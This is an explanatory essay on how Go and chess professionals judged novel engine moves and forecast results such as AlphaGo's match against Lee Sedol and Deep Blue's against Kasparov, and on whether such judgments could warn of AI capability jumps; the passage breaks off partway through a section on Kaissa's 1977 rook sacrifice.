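# How Go and chess experts recognised new ideas in machine play, and whether such recognition can warn of jumps in AI capability

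## What it means for experts to recognise a new machine move

Chess and Go are two-player board games with no dice or hidden information. Programmers have used chess to measure progress in artificial intelligence since about 1950, and Go since the late 1960s. An engine is a program that plays such a game or analyses positions in it, and the best engines now outplay the strongest humans at both. As engines improved, they made some moves that professionals took for mistakes and later adopted, and others that professionals praised more than they deserved. The record of these episodes is unusually good because players write down every move, commentators give verdicts during the game, and stronger engines can check those verdicts years later. The record therefore bears on the wider question of whether people who know a field well can tell from a machine's new ideas that its abilities have jumped,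 or are about to, before the scores make it obvious.

### The games and the machines

In chess each side tries to trap the other's king, and many games between strong players end in draws. Players value a knight or bishop at about three pawns, a rook at about five and a queen at about nine. A sacrifice means deliberately giving up material for an attack or a better position.

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture an enemy stone or connected group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins, and White gets a few extra points for moving second. Players describe moves by their distance from the edge. Stones on the third line secure territory along the side, while stones on the fourth build influence towards the centre. A shoulder hit is a stone placed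 diagonally above an enemy stone to press it down towards the edge. A 3-3 invasion is a stone on the point three lines in from both edges of a corner, usually underneath an opponent's stone. A joseki is a standard corner sequence that gives both sides a fair result.

The main machines, in order of date:

- 1974: Kaissa, a chess program by a Soviet team in Moscow, won the first World Computer Chess Championship.
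- 1980: Belle, a chess machine that Ken Thompson and Joe Condon built at Bell Labs from special-purpose circuits, won the third.
- 1992: TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program at IBM, came close to the best human players after learning from games against itself.
- 1996 and 1997: IBM's Deep Blue lost a match to the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 4–2, as the Internet Chess Club (2025) recounts. It won the rematch in New York in May 1997 by 3½–2½.
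- October 2015: AlphaGo Fan, the first version of the Go engine from Google's DeepMind to beat a professional, defeated the European champion Fan Hui 5–0.
- March 2016: AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of Go, 4–1.
- January and May 2017: AlphaGo Master completed a run of 60 online wins against professionals, then beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0.
- October 2017: DeepMind (2017) announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned without any human games and beat the version that defeated Lee by 100 games to 0.
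- December 2017: AlphaZero applied the same method to chess, the Japanese game shogi, and Go.
- 2019: David Wu released KataGo, a free Go engine that researchers often use to grade human moves.

### How an engine picks a move

The oldest method is search. The program generates the legal moves, the replies to each, and so on to some depth. It scores every final position and works backwards, assuming that each side chooses its best move. Deep Blue worked this way, examining 200 million positions a second, according to the Internet Chess Club. Strong human players calculate only from a handful of moves that look sensible, so they may never examine a move that looks absurd at first sight, whereas a search program can.

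The same procedure also produces strange moves that are bad. A program may give up material only to delay a loss until it falls beyond the last position in the search, a fault that programmers call the horizon effect.

An engine evaluates the positions at the end of its search. For decades programmers wrote the rules for this evaluation by hand, adding up material, king safety and so on. That never worked well in Go, where a stone's value depends on the whole board. AlphaGo instead combined a neural network that estimated the winner from the position with rollouts, which played the position to the end thousands of times using a fast, crude move-picker and counted the wins. Both methods estimate the chance of winning and ignore the margin, so an engine that is ahead may give up territory for safety, which looks like a slack move to a professional who is counting territory.

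To narrow the search, DeepMind's engineers trained a second network on games between strong humans, until it could give each legal move a probability that an expert would play it. These probabilities only guide the search, so the engine can still depart from human play. If an unlikely move keeps leading to good evaluations, the search examines it more, and the engine may play it even though its own network rates it as very unlikely for a human. AlphaGo did this at move 37 of its second game against Lee.

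Self-play, in which a program learns from games against itself, removes even that starting point in human habit. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves. Its network learned to predict the moves that its own search selected and the winners of its own games. As the network improved, it made the search stronger, which in turn produced better games to learn from. This process doesn't use professionals' views of what is proper. However, the program may play badly in positions that its own games seldom reach.

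### Unusual, new, good, strong

An expert who reacts to an engine's move may be making any of four judgments, and live commentary tends to mix them up. The move is unusual if strong players would not expect it in such a position. It is new if no recorded game contains it. It is good if it keeps or improves the chances of the side that plays it. And it may show general strength, meaning that the program would do well over many games against many opponents. Experts can recognise an unusual move from their own habits, but they need to search old games to tell whether it is new, use deep analysis or a stronger engine to tell whether it is good, and see a long run of results to judge the program's general strength.

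The last game of the 1997 match shows that a move can be good, and unusual for a machine of its time, without being new or being evidence about the power of the machine's search. Kasparov chose an opening line in which White can sacrifice a knight for a pawn. By his later account, quoted in the Chessprogramming wiki's *Kasparov versus Deep Blue 1997*, he knew the sacrifice was very strong but expected Deep Blue to retreat, because machines did not give up a piece without a concrete gain in sight. Deep Blue sacrificed at once and won in 19 moves. The sacrifice was already known, and Kasparov concluded that the human team had put it into the opening book, the store of prepared moves that a program plays without calculating.

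Chess players have a working definition of newness. Opening theory is their catalogue of moves from earlier competitive games, with an evaluation of each branch, and a "theoretical novelty" is a new idea that departs from it. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) measured this departure by comparing 76,562 games from 2008 with the opening tree of a commercial program, Fritz 12, and recording where each game first left the tree. Suppose each side advances its king's pawn two squares and brings out a knight, all familiar moves, and White then pushes its leftmost pawn two squares. If the tree lacks that push, it counts as the novelty, and the game has followed theory for four single moves.

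This test is objective and easy to apply, but limited. A player may leave the catalogue out of inspiration or ignorance, and Chassy and Gobet concede that one cannot always tell which. The test also doesn't measure quality, and they note that the chess community may need several years and hundreds of new games to establish whether a novelty is sound. A move that players once knew and then forgot counts as new when it comes back. The test is even less discriminating in Go, where Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) found, in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, that 99% of professional opening sequences are new by move 21, so nearly every game contains a novelty. Professionals are usually startled by something broader, a type of move in a type of position, and a database alone cannot determine when two positions are of the same type.

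Experts are also presumably worse than usual at judging a new move, because it leads away from positions they know. Chassy and Gobet describe experiments in which chess players did better on positions from openings they specialised in than on those from other openings. The difference was about one standard deviation of skill, enough to bring a grandmaster down to the level of a master.

Margaret Boden, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, defines creativity as the ability to come up with ideas that are new, surprising and valuable. In the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010), she distinguishes two kinds of newness. An idea is P-creative, for "psychological", if it is new to the person who has it, even if others had it earlier. It is H-creative, for "historical", if nobody is known to have had it before. In *Creativity in a nutshell*,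 she gives the example of a twelve-year-old girl who has never read Macbeth and compares the healing power of sleep to someone knitting up a ravelled sleeve. The girl's idea is P-creative but not H-creative, because Shakespeare had it first.

AlphaGo Zero is a machine example of the same case. After ten hours of training it favoured a weak corner move. According to *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Colyer, 2017), at 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion, in a joseki that professionals also use, and later it favoured a new variation. Although the joseki was new to the program, a professional looking only for new ideas would pass over it as already known and credit the later variation. Yet rediscovering the joseki from random play was arguably better evidence of what the training method could do.

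Boden also distinguishes between surprise at something unlikely, surprise at an idea that fits a familiar style but had gone unnoticed, and surprise at an idea that had seemed impossible. She adds that even fellow artists and scientists may struggle to see the value of an idea that changes the style itself. If the same is true in board games, experts should most often fail to see the value of the moves that depart furthest from familiar play, which are the ones an early warning most needs to catch.

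### Measuring strength, and jumps in strength

General strength has a standard measure, the Elo rating, a number from which one can compute the expected score between two players. If one player's rating is d points above the other's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For d = 200, the term 10^(-0.5) is about 0.316, so E = 1/1.316, or 0.76. The world chess federation, FIDE (2023), gives the same figure in its official table. It is not the chance of winning, because draws contribute to it. Milvang (2024), in *Statistical model for chess tournament simulations*, used 7.7 million rated games. In his data White players of about 2500 who faced opponents of about 2300 won 69.3% of their games, drew 17.3% and lost 13.4%. That makes 0.78 points a game, and the small excess fits the known advantage of moving first.

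Ratings are meaningful only within a pool of players, so Go ratings can't be compared with chess ratings. Colyer gives Go ratings of 3,144 for AlphaGo Fan, 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 5,185 for the fully trained AlphaGo Zero. The gap between Lee and Zero implies an expected score of 0.9998 for Zero, which is consistent with its 100–0 win over Lee.

A single match is much weaker evidence. Kasparov scored 6½ points out of 12 in his games against the two versions of Deep Blue. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that Deep Blue's 1997 victory does not imply that it had the higher rating. It dates the point when programs overtook the best human to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 was rated 2902 on a Swedish list of chess programs and Kasparov, the highest-rated human, was rated 2851. The two ratings come from different pools of players, so the exact year is uncertain.

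A capability jump is a gain in measured performance much larger than the earlier trend predicts for the period. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures such gains in years of progress at the earlier rate. If a quantity was rising by 2 a year when it reached 600, and it reached 800 five years later, the gain of 200 equals a hundred years of progress. Subtracting the five years it took gives a jump of 95 years. The group calls jumps of ten to a hundred years moderate and jumps of more than a hundred years large.

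By this measure, computer chess hardly jumped. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* fits a straight line to the best rating on the Swedish list and finds no jump worth ten or more years' progress between 1984 and 2018. The most notable departure, in 2008, was worth four years; AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* dates it to 2007 and puts it at a little over five. Part of it came from faster computers, which the testers introduced at about the same time, rather than from better programs. AlphaZero's advance also looks modest, although its style of play struck many observers as a break with the past. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018), the computer scientist Ed Felten estimated its rating at perhaps 3,500, against about 3,400 for Stockfish, the best conventional engine on his chart. That difference is two years of progress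 at the historical rate of some 50 points a year.

Whether an advance counts as a jump depends on the trend one assumes. AI Impacts counted eleven moderate jumps in the tonnage of British warships when it extended the record along straight lines or exponentials, and none when it used a hyperbola. The choice of units also matters. Felten points out that exponentiating Elo ratings gives a scale with identical predictions, on which the same steady improvement in chess looks explosive.

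Ten years is too long a unit for measuring jumps in today's general AI models. The research group Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. A model that beat the record by 28 points after one year would have made two years of progress in one, which is a jump of one year. A jump is different from a steeper trend, but the two can occur together. On three of the four measures in Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the best fit gave reasoning models both a one-off gain and a rate of improvement two to three times as fast. The fourth measure showed no acceleration.

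### Being wrong, and being late

Experts can miss a real advance, or they can raise a false alarm by crediting an advance that later checks do not support. A collection of famous misses cannot give an error rate, because hardly anyone remembers the odd-looking moves that experts correctly called bad. Suppose an engine plays 1,000 moves, of which ten contain a real advance, and experts credit eight of those ten and 40 of the other 990. They have missed only one in five of the real advances, but only eight of their 48 endorsements, or one in six, are correct.

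An early warning is a signal that arrives before results make the jump obvious, and early enough to act on. Its lead time is the time between the warning and the result that makes the jump obvious, so one has to choose that result in advance. For example, someone who announced on 1 May 1997 that machines had overtaken the best human chess players would have been ten days ahead of Deep Blue's match victory, but about nine years ahead of the rating lists showing this.

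Recognition lag is the time from a machine's move or result to its recognition by experts. It has three parts. Time to notice is how long experts take to see that a move is unusual, time to accept is how long they take to agree that it is good, and time to adopt is how long they take to use the idea in their own play. Live commentary helps to show when experts noticed a move, published analysis when they accepted it, and game records when they adopted it. The parts can overlap or change order. For example, players may copy a winning engine's move before anyone can explain why it works. They may also agree that a move is correct but never play it, because following it up takes more calculation than a human can manage. Adoption is the easiest part to measure but probably the least useful as a warning, since players seldom take up an engine's ideas before its results have drawn their attention.

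## Forecasts professionals made from a program's earlier games

The fullest record of experts predicting a program's next result from its earlier games comes from early 2016. On 27 January, DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui 5–0 the previous October and would play Lee Sedol in March. Professionals had six weeks to study the five games and predict the winner. Most picked Lee, who lost 4–1.

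### What players saw in the Fan Hui games

Go players hold grades called dan, with separate scales for amateurs and professionals. Fan was a professional 2-dan, while Lee held the highest grade, 9-dan. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, and a difference of one amateur grade corresponds to roughly one stone.

Toby Manning, the British amateur who refereed the October match, had already lost to AlphaGo by about 17 points during preliminary talks with DeepMind, according to his account in *Special Computer Go insert covering the AlphaGo v Fan Hui match* (Diamond, 2016). He thought the program was clearly of dan strength but doubted that it had reached professional strength, because it seemed to make a couple of elementary errors that he was too weak to exploit. He allowed that it might have been playing safe because it was ahead. He told Nature's reporter,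 in Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, that he went into the October match expecting Fan to win. Fan also expected to win. So a forecast based on AlphaGo's earlier play had already failed before anyone predicted the result against Lee.

Manning's commentary, which drew on discussions with Fan and with Aja Huang of DeepMind, lists mistakes on both sides. In the second game AlphaGo went wrong in a long corner sequence, and Fan missed the refutation. In the third it gave away a very large corner without getting enough in return, and Manning called one of its moves there "particularly crass". Fan was winning that game until he overreached. In the fourth AlphaGo built a wall by attacking, but White's strength in the next corner made the wall useless. On this reading, Fan lost largely because his mistakes were bigger, and a stronger player would have punished AlphaGo's.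 Fan also won two of the five faster games they played.

Myungwan Kim, a Korean 9-dan, gave the most influential professional reading. He was shocked at first, and said in the American Go E-Journal's *Myungwan Kim 9P to Analyze Fan Hui-AlphaGo games this Friday* (2016) that the program had played like a human professional. He was more critical after a long broadcast analysis, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s AlphaGo “plays just like a human,” says top ranked Go player* (2016). He found its style gentle and patient, and wondered whether its training games had come mostly from Japanese players. He thought its main weakness was that it didn't understand sente, roughly the initiative, which a player has after making a move that the opponent must answer. He also saw strengths, including a bold choice in the last game that many humans would have been afraid to make.

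Other strong players found similar faults. *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* (2016), a blog post collecting pre-match predictions, reports that the 9-dan Kang Dongyun saw "huge mistakes" where a standard procedure was necessary. An Younggil, an 8-dan, thought that AlphaGo copied common patterns in positions where it should have departed from them. Kim made much the same complaint, and said that AlphaGo struggled to connect events in different parts of the board.

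Rémi Coulom, who wrote the rival program Crazy Stone, offered a technical reason for that last weakness. AlphaGo's network processed the board through twelve layers of small filters. The first layer reached two points outward from any stone and each of the other eleven reached one point further, for a total of 13, while opposite edges of the board are 18 points apart. A fight on one side might therefore have no influence on the network's evaluation of the other side. The argument was sound for the network alone, but search can make up for what a network misses. The version that beat Lee still had twelve layers, so its reach can hardly have grown unless DeepMind enlarged the filters.

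Some of the other apparent faults may not have been mistakes. Because AlphaGo ignored the margin of victory, its safe play in a winning position could look like a lack of understanding. Diamond, the president of the British Go Association, noticed that it played conservatively when well ahead and aggressively when well behind. Hajin Lee, a Korean professional who added comments to Manning's, suggested that it might play better against a stronger opponent. Five wins over a weaker player can establish a program's minimum strength, but they are much weaker evidence of its maximum. The lost corner in the third game is harder to explain this way, because AlphaGo was in trouble there and needed its best moves.

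### The predictions

Kim said an AlphaGo win over Lee was "not going to happen". Judging from the October games, he thought the program would need a handicap, though he allowed that it might improve significantly by March. Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, had believed that no program would beat the best humans for at least ten years. The Fan Hui result made him doubt this, but he still expected Lee to win. Lynn, a Korea specialist at the University of British Columbia, records his predicted score as 5–0 or 4–1. Kang thought AlphaGo would win some games but lose the match. He disagreed with people who said Lee was getting a million dollars for nothing, and added that he would have feared the result in Lee's place. Lee Changho, another 9-dan, also expected Lee Sedol to win, but noted that DeepMind had presumably issued the challenge because it saw a chance of winning.

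Officials and scientists also mostly expected the human to win. The British Go Association's *AlphaGo Match against Fan Hui* quotes Yang Jaeho, secretary general of the Korean Baduk Association (baduk is Korean for Go), as predicting that the computer would win one or two games but not the match. Jonathan Schaeffer, the computer scientist whose program solved draughts, said he would bet on the human because experience had counted for a lot in chess and draughts. He compared AlphaGo to a child prodigy, but thought it could reach the top within a year or two.

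Lee predicted that he would win 5–0, or 4–1 at worst. He knew DeepMind had been improving the program since October, but said four or five months was not long enough. The day before the match he was less sure. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Lee still sure of beating AlphaGo*, he told reporters that after hearing an explanation of the algorithm, he thought it might have acquired human intuition to some extent. He still expected to win, but probably not by 5–0.

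A few people disagreed with the majority. Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance. Diamond had expected a program that could beat the top players to take another five to ten years, but he now said that it might be imminent and that the Lee match "may well be that day". An AI researcher quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) thought superhuman play was quite likely to be within reach. Gu Li, a 9-dan, was certain that the program would eventually defeat humans but gave no date. Yoo Changhyuk, the head coach of the Korean team, said that Lee would win easily if AlphaGo still played as it had in October, but that nobody outside DeepMind knew how much it had improved.

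The people who rated AlphaGo's chances higher had often learned something that was not in the games. In her comments on the game records, Hajin Lee doubted that AlphaGo could challenge the world's best. After hearing more about the program, she told Nature she was "just amazed how strong it was" and called the match even. Lee Sedol lowered his forecast for himself after hearing the algorithm explained. DeepMind's David Silver, who had seen the unpublished versions, said the team would be very disappointed to lose. These are only three cases, and Silver had an obvious interest, but they suggest that information about how the program worked and how it was developing was more useful for forecasting than further study of the October games.

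### Forums, polls and forecasting sites

Amateurs favoured Lee as heavily as professionals did. In a poll of 113 members of the forum Life in 19x19, 80 expected Lee to win, 23 picked AlphaGo and 10 thought the match was too close to call. The most popular prediction was 4–1 to Lee, with 35 votes, while 12 people chose 4–1 to AlphaGo. *Artificial Intelligence versus Lee Sedol* reports that 75% to 85% backed Lee in most other polls and in a Dutch prize contest, whose 106 entrants included some of Europe's strongest amateurs.

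These votes were not independent of the professionals' readings. One forum member who voted for Lee by 3–2 cited the British commentary and An's list of mistakes. On Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, one forecaster set out Kim's list of weaknesses, cited the British commentary as a second expert source, and put AlphaGo's chance of winning at 20%. The forecaster was somewhat sceptical of both sources but was reassured by the mistaken belief that they agreed. The forecaster counted Diamond among those who thought Lee would win, but Diamond had reported no obvious weaknesses apart from the safe play and a few unnecessary forcing moves, and had suggested that DeepMind might have fixed even those. The doubt in his article came from a quotation of Hajin Lee, who had since moved to 50%. A few professional opinions thus reached the public as a broad consensus, with some of the dissent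 left out.

The forum members who tried to extrapolate disagreed about the rate of improvement. In *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol, who will win?*, seigenblues argued against assuming six months of steady progress, because computer Go had always advanced in large jumps with long plateaus between them. According to another member, the published figures showed that some 700 more processors and 100 more graphics chips had raised AlphaGo's rating only from 3,140 to 3,168. That was good evidence that extra hardware had almost stopped helping, but DeepMind could also train better networks, and a forum member had given the company a new collection of professional games in December.

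A member called pookpooi took the opposite approach. He started from weak second-hand evidence that AlphaGo had been a British amateur 3-dan around February 2015, put it at about 9-dan by October, and extrapolated. He predicted that AlphaGo would reach about 13-dan in March and win 5–0 if it kept growing steadily, or reach about 11-dan and win narrowly if it plateaued. He called this a guess for fun, and two uncertain points can't support more than a guess. But his forecast picked the right winner in every case because it assumed AlphaGo was changing quickly.

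### What the published results implied

Silver (2016), the paper that announced AlphaGo, covered far more games than the five against Fan. It reported that AlphaGo had won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs. A poster in the forum thread *Google's AlphaGo defeats Fan Hui 2p, 19x19, no handi, 5-0* quoted the details. On a single machine, with five seconds a move, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games. When it gave its opponents four handicap stones, it still won 77% of games against Crazy Stone, 86% against Zen and 99% against Pachi. The version that played Fan ran on many machines and won 77% of its games against the single-machine version.

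On DeepMind's later chart, Crazy Stone has a rating of about 1,900 and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan about 3,100. A gap of 1,200 points gives an expected score of 0.999, so AlphaGo was far ahead of other programs. But no program had played Lee, and comparing AlphaGo with him required human ratings. In the forum, seigenblues took Fan's rating from a public list as 2,900 and Lee's as 3,500. Since DeepMind had tied its scale to Fan, AlphaGo's 3,144 could be compared with these numbers. The formula from the previous section then gives the October version an expected score of 0.11 a game against Lee. If one treats that as its chance of winning each game, it had about a 1% chance of winning at least three out of five.

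Fan had played few rated games, and another member thought his true rating might be nearer 3,000. If AlphaGo's rating is also raised by 100 points, its expected score rises to 0.19 and its chance of winning the match to about 5%. This evidence suggests that the professionals' assessment of the October version of AlphaGo was about right.

The handicap games suggested a higher level. In 2012 Zen had beaten the 9-dan Takemiya Masaki with a four-stone handicap. *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*, on computer-go.info, treats a professional 9-dan as equal to an amateur 9-dan and four stones as worth three and a half grades, which puts Zen at about 5½-dan. The single-machine version of AlphaGo gave Zen the same handicap and won 86% of the time, so by this reckoning even that version was at least level with a top professional. This estimate is uncertain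 because Takemiya's game was an exhibition, five seconds a move may have hurt Zen more than AlphaGo, and programs with similar search methods may share weaknesses that a human would not have. But the two estimates are far enough apart that a careful forecaster should have been less confident than Kim or Ke.

### Did the program simply improve?

One can defend the professionals by saying that they judged the October version correctly and that a different program turned up in March. The ratings support this. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero puts the version that beat Lee 595 points above the version that beat Fan, at 3,739 against 3,144, which gives

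E = 1/(1 + 10^(-595/400)) = 0.97.

The March version would have been expected to score 97% against its predecessor.

DeepMind achieved this gain by making AlphaGo's two networks larger, training them for longer and using better games to train the value network, which estimates the winner from a position. It had trained the first value network on games that the move-picking network played against itself without search. For the version that played Lee, it used fast games by the complete AlphaGo, which was a much stronger player, and repeated the process several times. The *AlphaGo tutorial slides* label the October program version 13 and the one that played in Seoul version 18.

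The figure of 97% is less reliable than it looks because the ratings behind it come partly from games between AlphaGo versions at five seconds a move. The AlphaGo Zero paper warns that using such games alone would make the ratings unrealistically high. To correct this, DeepMind included the results of the matches against Fan and Lee in the calculation. Because Lee's defeat was used to calculate the rating of 3,739, that rating can't independently explain the defeat. Even if the real gain in rating was only half as large, the newer version would still have had an expected score of 0.85 against the older one.

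So the defence holds for what the professionals said about the games, but not for their predictions about the March match. Everyone knew that DeepMind was still working on the program, and Huang said two weeks before the match that it was getting "stronger and stronger". A forecaster had to judge both how strong AlphaGo had been in October and how likely it was to improve greatly by March. Suppose the old version had a 1% chance of winning the match, and an improved version, rated 3,739 against Lee's 3,500, had a 94% chance. Somebody who gave AlphaGo a 20% chance overall was then in effect putting the chance of a large improvement at about one in five.

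Professional skill at Go helps with the first judgment but hardly at all with the second. Lee knew better than almost anyone how long a human takes to climb from Fan's level to his own, and that experience probably misled him. Yoo's conditional forecast was the most accurate statement by a leading professional because he said what he could judge and left the rest open. But it was of little use as a warning until somebody estimated the chance that the condition would fail.

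### Two older forecasts

Chess experts made a similar mistake in 1997. Kasparov had beaten Deep Blue 4–2 the year before, winning the last two games, and commentators took this as proof that he had learned how to beat the machine. According to EBSCO's *Deep Blue Beats Kasparov in Chess*, they unanimously predicted an easy win in the rematch, and one expected him to win every game, though "unanimously" may be an exaggeration in a short encyclopedia article. Most commentators noticed that IBM had doubled the computer's speed, but they gave too little weight to a redesigned chess chip that evaluated positions better and to the chess knowledge the team had added after the grandmaster Joel Benjamin found gaps during test games.

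A simple calculation would have made the forecasters more cautious. Deep Blue's two points out of six in 1996 correspond to a rating about 120 points below Kasparov's. If it had improved by only the usual 50 points over the next year, it would have been 70 points behind, with an expected score of 2.4 out of six. The 3½ points it scored in 1997 are not far above that for such a short match. Kasparov may well have remained the stronger player, as the later rating lists suggest, but the evidence did not support a prediction that he would win easily.

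A forecast from backgammon looks much better. In July 1979 the program BKG 9.8, by Hans Berliner of Carnegie Mellon University, played the world champion, Luigi Villa, in Monte Carlo. Berliner (1980) reports in *Computer Backgammon* that the former world champion Paul Magriel gave the program a 35% to 40% chance of winning. Berliner thought this too enthusiastic, but the program won 7–1.

Magriel had played BKG, been surprised by how well it did, and then helped Berliner's team improve the program's decisions about doubling the stakes, so he was judging the current version or one very close to it. The players at the tournament expected little of BKG because the backgammon machines then on sale were too weak to challenge them. But BKG was beating the best of those machines 78% of the time, and in May it had won its first two matches in a small tournament before losing to the eventual winner.

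Even so, a single match cannot show whether 35% or 40% was right. Backgammon is partly a game of chance, and Berliner says the program had the better dice, so the result is compatible with Magriel's estimate and also with a lower one. Magriel's forecast is notable because he gave a probability, and a high one for a program that had lost to weak players at its own university the year before. Berliner, who knew the program best, was more pessimistic, so inside knowledge does not always make a forecast more optimistic.

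### Was there a jump to predict?

Computer chess ratings had risen steadily, so the experts of 1997 had hardly any jump to miss. They failed to extend the trend by one year. Felten's post for Princeton CITP used the ratings record to argue that exponential growth in computer speed, along with better algorithms, can produce only linear growth in playing strength.

The history of Go is harder to read. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* quotes a warning from David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go, that the early ratings are poor because programs seldom entered human tournaments. Handicap games against professionals are a better guide. Diamond's history of Go programs includes these wins, to which the table adds AlphaGo's:

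| Date | Program | Handicap | Professional opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | MoGo | 9 stones | an 8-dan |
| 2009 | MoGo, Many Faces of Go | 7 stones | not named |
| 2010–11 | Zen | 6 stones | not named |
| March 2012 | Zen | 4 stones | Takemiya Masaki, 9-dan |
| June 2013 | Zen | 3 stones | a top professional |
| October 2015 | AlphaGo | none | Fan Hui, 2-dan |
| March 2016 | AlphaGo | none | Lee Sedol, 9-dan |

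From 2008 to 2013 the handicap fell by six stones, or 1.2 a year. At that rate the last three stones would have gone by about the end of 2015. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in program strength and estimated that programs would pass the best humans in about four years. Both calculations came within a year or so of the Lee match, while Ke and Diamond still expected to wait five or ten years. The table makes the method look better than it is, because it contains only the programs' wins, and Diamond wasn't sure how seriously the professionals took such exhibitions.

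Anyone who looked only at the latest results would have been less impressed, because progress seemed to have stalled. In 2014 Crazy Stone lost a match without handicap to Franz-Jozef Dickhut, a German amateur 6-dan. In October 2015, the month of the Fan Hui match, Zen also lost to him, 3–1. In both matches the program won the first game by a point and a half. Compared with this plateau, AlphaGo was a jump. It won most of its games against Crazy Stone while giving a four-stone handicap, which puts it at least three and a half grades ahead, or about three years of progress at the earlier rate. That is a big step for one program, but well short of the ten years AI Impacts requires for a moderate jump.

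Part of the jump in strength came from greater resources. As computer-go.info notes, one event in November 2014 used laptops with two processor cores, while AlphaGo used 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips against Fan. Miles Brundage, a researcher on AI policy, argued in 2016 that one should adjust for hardware, training data and team size before calling the result a break in the trend. srconstantin (2017) takes up his argument in *Performance Trends in AI* and also stresses how much more hardware and data AlphaGo used than earlier programs. One should expect more from a team of 15 to 20 people with Google's computers than from one or two programmers with a desktop machine.

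Forum members had the same dispute. One wanted to see AlphaGo and a rival on identical home computers before deciding how much better it was. Another replied that the single-machine version already won most of its four-stone games, so the advance could not be just a matter of adding machines. That is a fair point, but the single machine had 48 processors and eight graphics chips, while Crazy Stone had 32 processors and Zen had eight. Nobody published a match on equal hardware, which would have settled the dispute. Adjusting for hardware matters much more for judging how good the ideas were than for predicting whether Lee would lose, because DeepMind was going to bring its large computers to Seoul.

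The gain between October and March is harder to attribute to hardware. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, said before the match that AlphaGo was using roughly the same computing power as against Fan, although it ran on a new type of chip that evaluated the networks faster. The published results imply that one handicap stone was worth somewhat more than 200 rating points, so the 595-point gain equals between two and three stones. DeepMind made that gain in five months, when at the old rate it would have taken about two years.

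New methods can improve much faster than the level of their first programs suggests. The chess engine Giraffe, which learned to evaluate positions with a neural network, was rated only 2412 in 2015, about the level of programs from the late 1990s. Somebody who examined its games that year would have found plenty of bad moves and could have correctly concluded that it was no threat to that year's leading programs. srconstantin thought it quite possible that engines of this kind would improve with tuning. By the end of 2017 AlphaZero, built by a much larger team with far more computing power, had overtaken the best conventional engine.

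Professionals forecasting the Lee match had even less evidence than the later ratings suggest. DeepMind published no games by the improved version before the match began on 9 March, so nobody outside the company could have recognised any new ideas it had found since October.

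## First reactions to surprising moves during play

Professionals first saw the improved AlphaGo's ideas in Seoul, while the games were still undecided. Such reactions are useful evidence because the result can't have influenced them. But commentators speak in a hurry, and people who repeat their remarks later tend to tidy them up. The two best-known cases come from a computer chess tournament in 1977 and from AlphaGo's second game against Lee. In both, the record of who said what, and when, differs from the usual story.

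### Kaissa's rook

The second World Computer Chess Championship began in Toronto on 7 August 1977. Kaissa, the Soviet program that had won the first championship, played Black against Duchess, a Duke University program that the organisers had ranked ninth of 16. Peter Jennings, who covered the event for Byte (1978), says people expected Kaissa to win easily. The former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik was in the audience, and David Levy, an international master, gave the crowd a commentary.

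In the game score in Chess Programming Wiki's *WCCC 1977*, Kaissa, playing Black, was a pawn down when White's queen gave check from a8 on move 34. The natural reply was to move the king out of check with 34...Kg7. Kaissa instead played 34...Re8, putting a rook between the queen and the king, where White could take it for nothing. White took it, and Kaissa resigned 14 moves later.

The king move would have lost much faster:

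- 35.Qf8+ puts the white queen next to the black king, with no other piece protecting it. Black has to take it, because Black's own men fill four of the squares around the king and White attacks the other three.
- 36.Bh6+ gives check with a bishop. Black can block with a bishop on g7 or move the king back to g8.
- 37.Rc8+ gives check along the back row. Black can only put the queen or the rook in the way. White captures whatever blocks the check, and it is checkmate by move 39 at the latest.

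The rook sacrifice prevents this by opening the line from Kaissa's queen on d6 to f8, which the rook on e7 had blocked. Once White has taken the rook on e8, the black queen guards f8, and White can no longer sacrifice there. The natural-looking move lost at once. Byte calls the sacrifice necessary, though Kaissa could also have blocked the check with its queen and lost a lot of material.

As the story is usually told, the masters in the hall, including Botvinnik, thought 34...Re8 was a bug. The Soviet team then entered 34...Kg7 overnight, and Kaissa's analysis found a queen sacrifice that none of the spectators had seen. Botvinnik's reaction is less certain than the moves, because Byte and Sports Illustrated's *Let's go, big beige machine!* mention that he was there but not what he thought of 34...Re8.

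The masters could have calculated the line, since each of White's moves is a check and Black has few replies. They probably never started, because strong players don't normally consider leaving a queen unprotected beside the enemy king. Once somebody pointed out the move, anyone with a chess set could confirm in a few minutes that it worked. The time to accept was therefore about a day, nearly all of it spent finding the move.

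### The bug was eight moves earlier

Sports Illustrated and Byte both report that Kaissa lost the game because of a bug, but neither blames the rook sacrifice. Sports Illustrated doesn't name a move. It says the Soviet team had reprogrammed Kaissa a few weeks before the tournament and failed to find a bug. Byte says the changes were made on the evening before the first round, and it identifies the faulty move as 26...Qf5, a queen move eight moves before the sacrifice.

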